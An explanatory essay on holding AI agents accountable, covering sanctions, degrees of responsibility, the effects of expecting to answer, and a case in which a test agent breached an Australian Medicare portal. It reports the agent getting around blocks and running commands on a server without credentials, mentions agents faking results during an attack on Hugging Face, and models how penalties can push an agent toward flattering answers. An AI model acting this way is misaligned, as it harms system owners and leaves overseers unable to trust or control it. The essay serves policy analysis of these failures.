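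An organisation could use an agent that explains itself well to avoid answering for its own decisions. If a bank's agent refuses a loan and then handles every complaint about the refusal, the customer may never reach the manager who set the lending rule. Customers would need a right to question the bank's staff as well.

### Sanctions without suffering

Explanations may not be enough without the threat of sanctions. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), Williams, Cloete and colleagues argue that principles such as transparency are ineffective unless someone can hold an entity accountable for complying with them. Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), where he objected that we could hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires something that can suffer.

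How much this matters depends on what the account-taker wants to achieve:

| Purpose | Does the agent need to suffer? | What it does need |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution, or giving a wrongdoer what they deserve | Yes | A capacity for suffering, and probably for guilt |
| Deterrence | No | The ability to foresee a penalty and a reason to avoid it |
| Learning | No | A way to correct its plans, norms or training |
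| Protecting people from a repeat | No | Limits on its authority that it can't override |
| Repairing the harm | No | Money or the ability to put things right, usually its owner's |
| Restoring trust | Not necessarily | Evidence that its conduct has changed |

The objection holds for retribution. A family that wants someone to face up to what happened will not be satisfied when a company deletes a program. They may also need a person to show remorse before they trust the company again.

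Deterrence, by contrast, can work on something that feels nothing. The BDI agent that compared the price of a train ticket with the likely fine had no feelings, but a higher fine would change its choice. Companies can't feel pain either, and courts fine them because fines affect what managers and shareholders do, though a small enough fine won't. In Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

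A penalty therefore has to change the agent's goals or reach someone who controls the agent. Telling a language model that it has lost ten points may do neither. An agent that learns to avoid penalties may also learn to hide its failures, as some agents did when they faked results during the attack on Hugging Face.

Withdrawing authority from an agent limits the damage it can do, whatever its motives. Suppose a company responds to a bad order by lowering its purchasing agent's spending limit from £5,000 to £500 per order. If separate software enforces the limit, the most the company can lose on the next order falls by 90%, even if the agent is indifferent to the change.

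When an agent fails, it may not be obvious which agents should lose their authority. A company might run 300 copies of the same model, all with the same fault. Suspending only the copy that failed leaves the other 299 able to repeat the mistake, but suspending them all may interrupt work that the fault doesn't affect. The restriction should apply wherever the fault can cause harm, which might mean every copy allowed to place orders.

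### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be difficult or impossible to tell who was responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI agents make this problem worse, because one team may train the model, another may connect it to tools, and a customer may write the instructions.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much each contribution mattered:

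```
degree of responsibility  =  1 / (k + 1)
```

Here k is the smallest number of other contributions that would have to change before this one became decisive. A party that contributed nothing to the outcome gets 0.

In an 11 to 0 vote, one voter could reverse the result only after five others had switched sides, making the vote 6 to 5. Each voter therefore bears a responsibility of 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, any member of the majority could have reversed the result alone, so each of them bears a responsibility of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. Du and Chen's system uses the same idea to assign grades after an accident.

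Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what a party knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. As far as each of them knew, the chance of firing the live bullet was one in ten, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

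But these numbers don't determine who deserves a sanction. Suppose an agent breaks into a website, and the break-in was possible only because the agent's developer had removed a safeguard and the website had a flaw. Keeping the safeguard or fixing the flaw would have prevented it, so the developer and the website's owner both have a degree of responsibility of 1, even though most people would blame them very differently.

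An organisation could also reduce everyone's share by adding approvers. If a committee of 21 that decides by majority vote approved a dangerous agent unanimously, each member's share would be only 1/11. The RACI matrix, a management tool, avoids this by making one person accountable for each activity. Any number of people can be responsible for doing the work, but only the accountable person has the authority to approve or refuse it. If a company named such a person for every agent it deployed, outsiders would know whom to question before anyone had worked out what caused a failure.

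### What expecting to answer does to people

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments, and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, and if they don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they decided than about the result.

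Under other conditions, accountability can make judgments worse. People who know the audience's opinion often move towards it. Those who have already committed to a decision tend to put their effort into defending it. Thinking harder can also backfire, for example when people try to use every piece of information and give weight to irrelevant details.

Cranefield and Oren accept that systems hard-wired to demonstrate accountability could inherit their designers' biases, but they expect rational agents not to show the caution that March and Olsen observed in people.

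A simple calculation shows how penalties alone can make such an agent cautious. Suppose it can choose a standard plan that works 90% of the time or an unusual one that works 95% of the time. Success is worth 20. If the standard plan fails, the account-taker accepts that it was standard practice and imposes a penalty of only 2. If the unusual plan fails, the penalty is 30:

```
Standard plan:   0.90 × 20  −  0.10 × 2   =  17.8
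Unusual plan:    0.95 × 20  −  0.05 × 30  =  17.5
```

The agent rationally chooses the plan that fails twice as often, because the penalties give that plan the higher score. If both failures carried a penalty of 2, the unusual plan would score 18.9 and the agent would choose it. The account-taker, not the agent's designer, has to correct this kind of caution.

If an agent avoids a penalty whenever the account-taker likes its answer, it has an incentive to say what the account-taker believes. It might also continue with a failing plan because abandoning it would trigger an inquiry sooner.

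Artificial agents could still avoid some human problems. A BDI agent doesn't get tired or embarrassed, and it can ignore any fact that isn't a condition of its plans. It's less clear that language models would avoid these problems, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of conformity and self-justification. Researchers could test them by adapting the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, for instance by varying whether a model is told of an inquiry before or after it commits to an answer.

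### The Medicare portal

In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It hit blocks there too but found a way around them, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

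The agent ran commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

Government emails and text messages released in November show what happened next. The Australian dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*:

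- *19 June*: The agent enters the portal. In the United States it is still 18 June.
- *12 August*: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- *10 September*: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- *11 September*: The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
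- *15 September*: They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and take the portal offline.
- *19 September*: The prime minister's office hears about the breach.

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 days before telling the government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

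In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company should have informed those affected much sooner and had learned to share even partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The government therefore also had to explain why its systems missed the intrusion, which Albanese had already said investigators would examine.

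Government agencies carried out a rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He also announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. These measures are meant to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI has received no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It is therefore still unclear whether anyone broke the law.

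Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has not published the full review, and that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Gibbons counts full public disclosure as part of a guarantee of non-repetition, so by her standard this remedy is incomplete.

People carried out every phase of the process, though an agent could have helped with each:

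| Phase | What people did | What an agent could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | OpenAI's staff found it almost two months later | Reported the first refusal and asked whether to continue |
| Information | OpenAI emailed the agency, whose staff checked their own logs | Supplied a timed list of its requests, the blocks it met and how it got past them |
| Debate | Kwon answered the committee's questions | Answered questions about its choices, with reruns to test the answers |
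| Judgment and remedy | Agencies recommended changes and ministers accepted them | Tested a proposed rule in a simulation, then followed it |

An early report would have made the most difference, but an agent that ignores a refusal may not report it either. A separate program that watched for attempts to get past a block would have been more reliable. OpenAI had kept records of the run, but nobody had noticed the breach in them. By October, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on a wider review of about 50 petabytes of data, using AI models to help with the search.

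Ministers were angriest about how and when OpenAI told the government. Only OpenAI's staff could explain those decisions, because the agent had finished its work long before the company made them. AI may still have played a small part, since Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI used AI to help write the email.

### What the law asks of developers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act places duties on people and organisations, not on AI systems. The duties Constantino lists for high-risk systems are technical documentation, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. He argues that the oversight rules bind developers and deployers together, though he acknowledges that others may read one of the two main articles as applying only to developers. The EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National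 Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Australia already prohibits computer intrusion, but AI companies there can choose whether to report a breach by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

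The rapid review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. It also suggested exploring protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. A company that expects a penalty for every failure it reports has a reason to look less carefully for failures.

Another option in the review is a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply to a company that hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it is responsible for developing. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions instead of looking for someone who intended the agent's action, which would narrow the culpability gap. They would need records of what the company tested, what it knew, who approved the agent's release and what the agent did.
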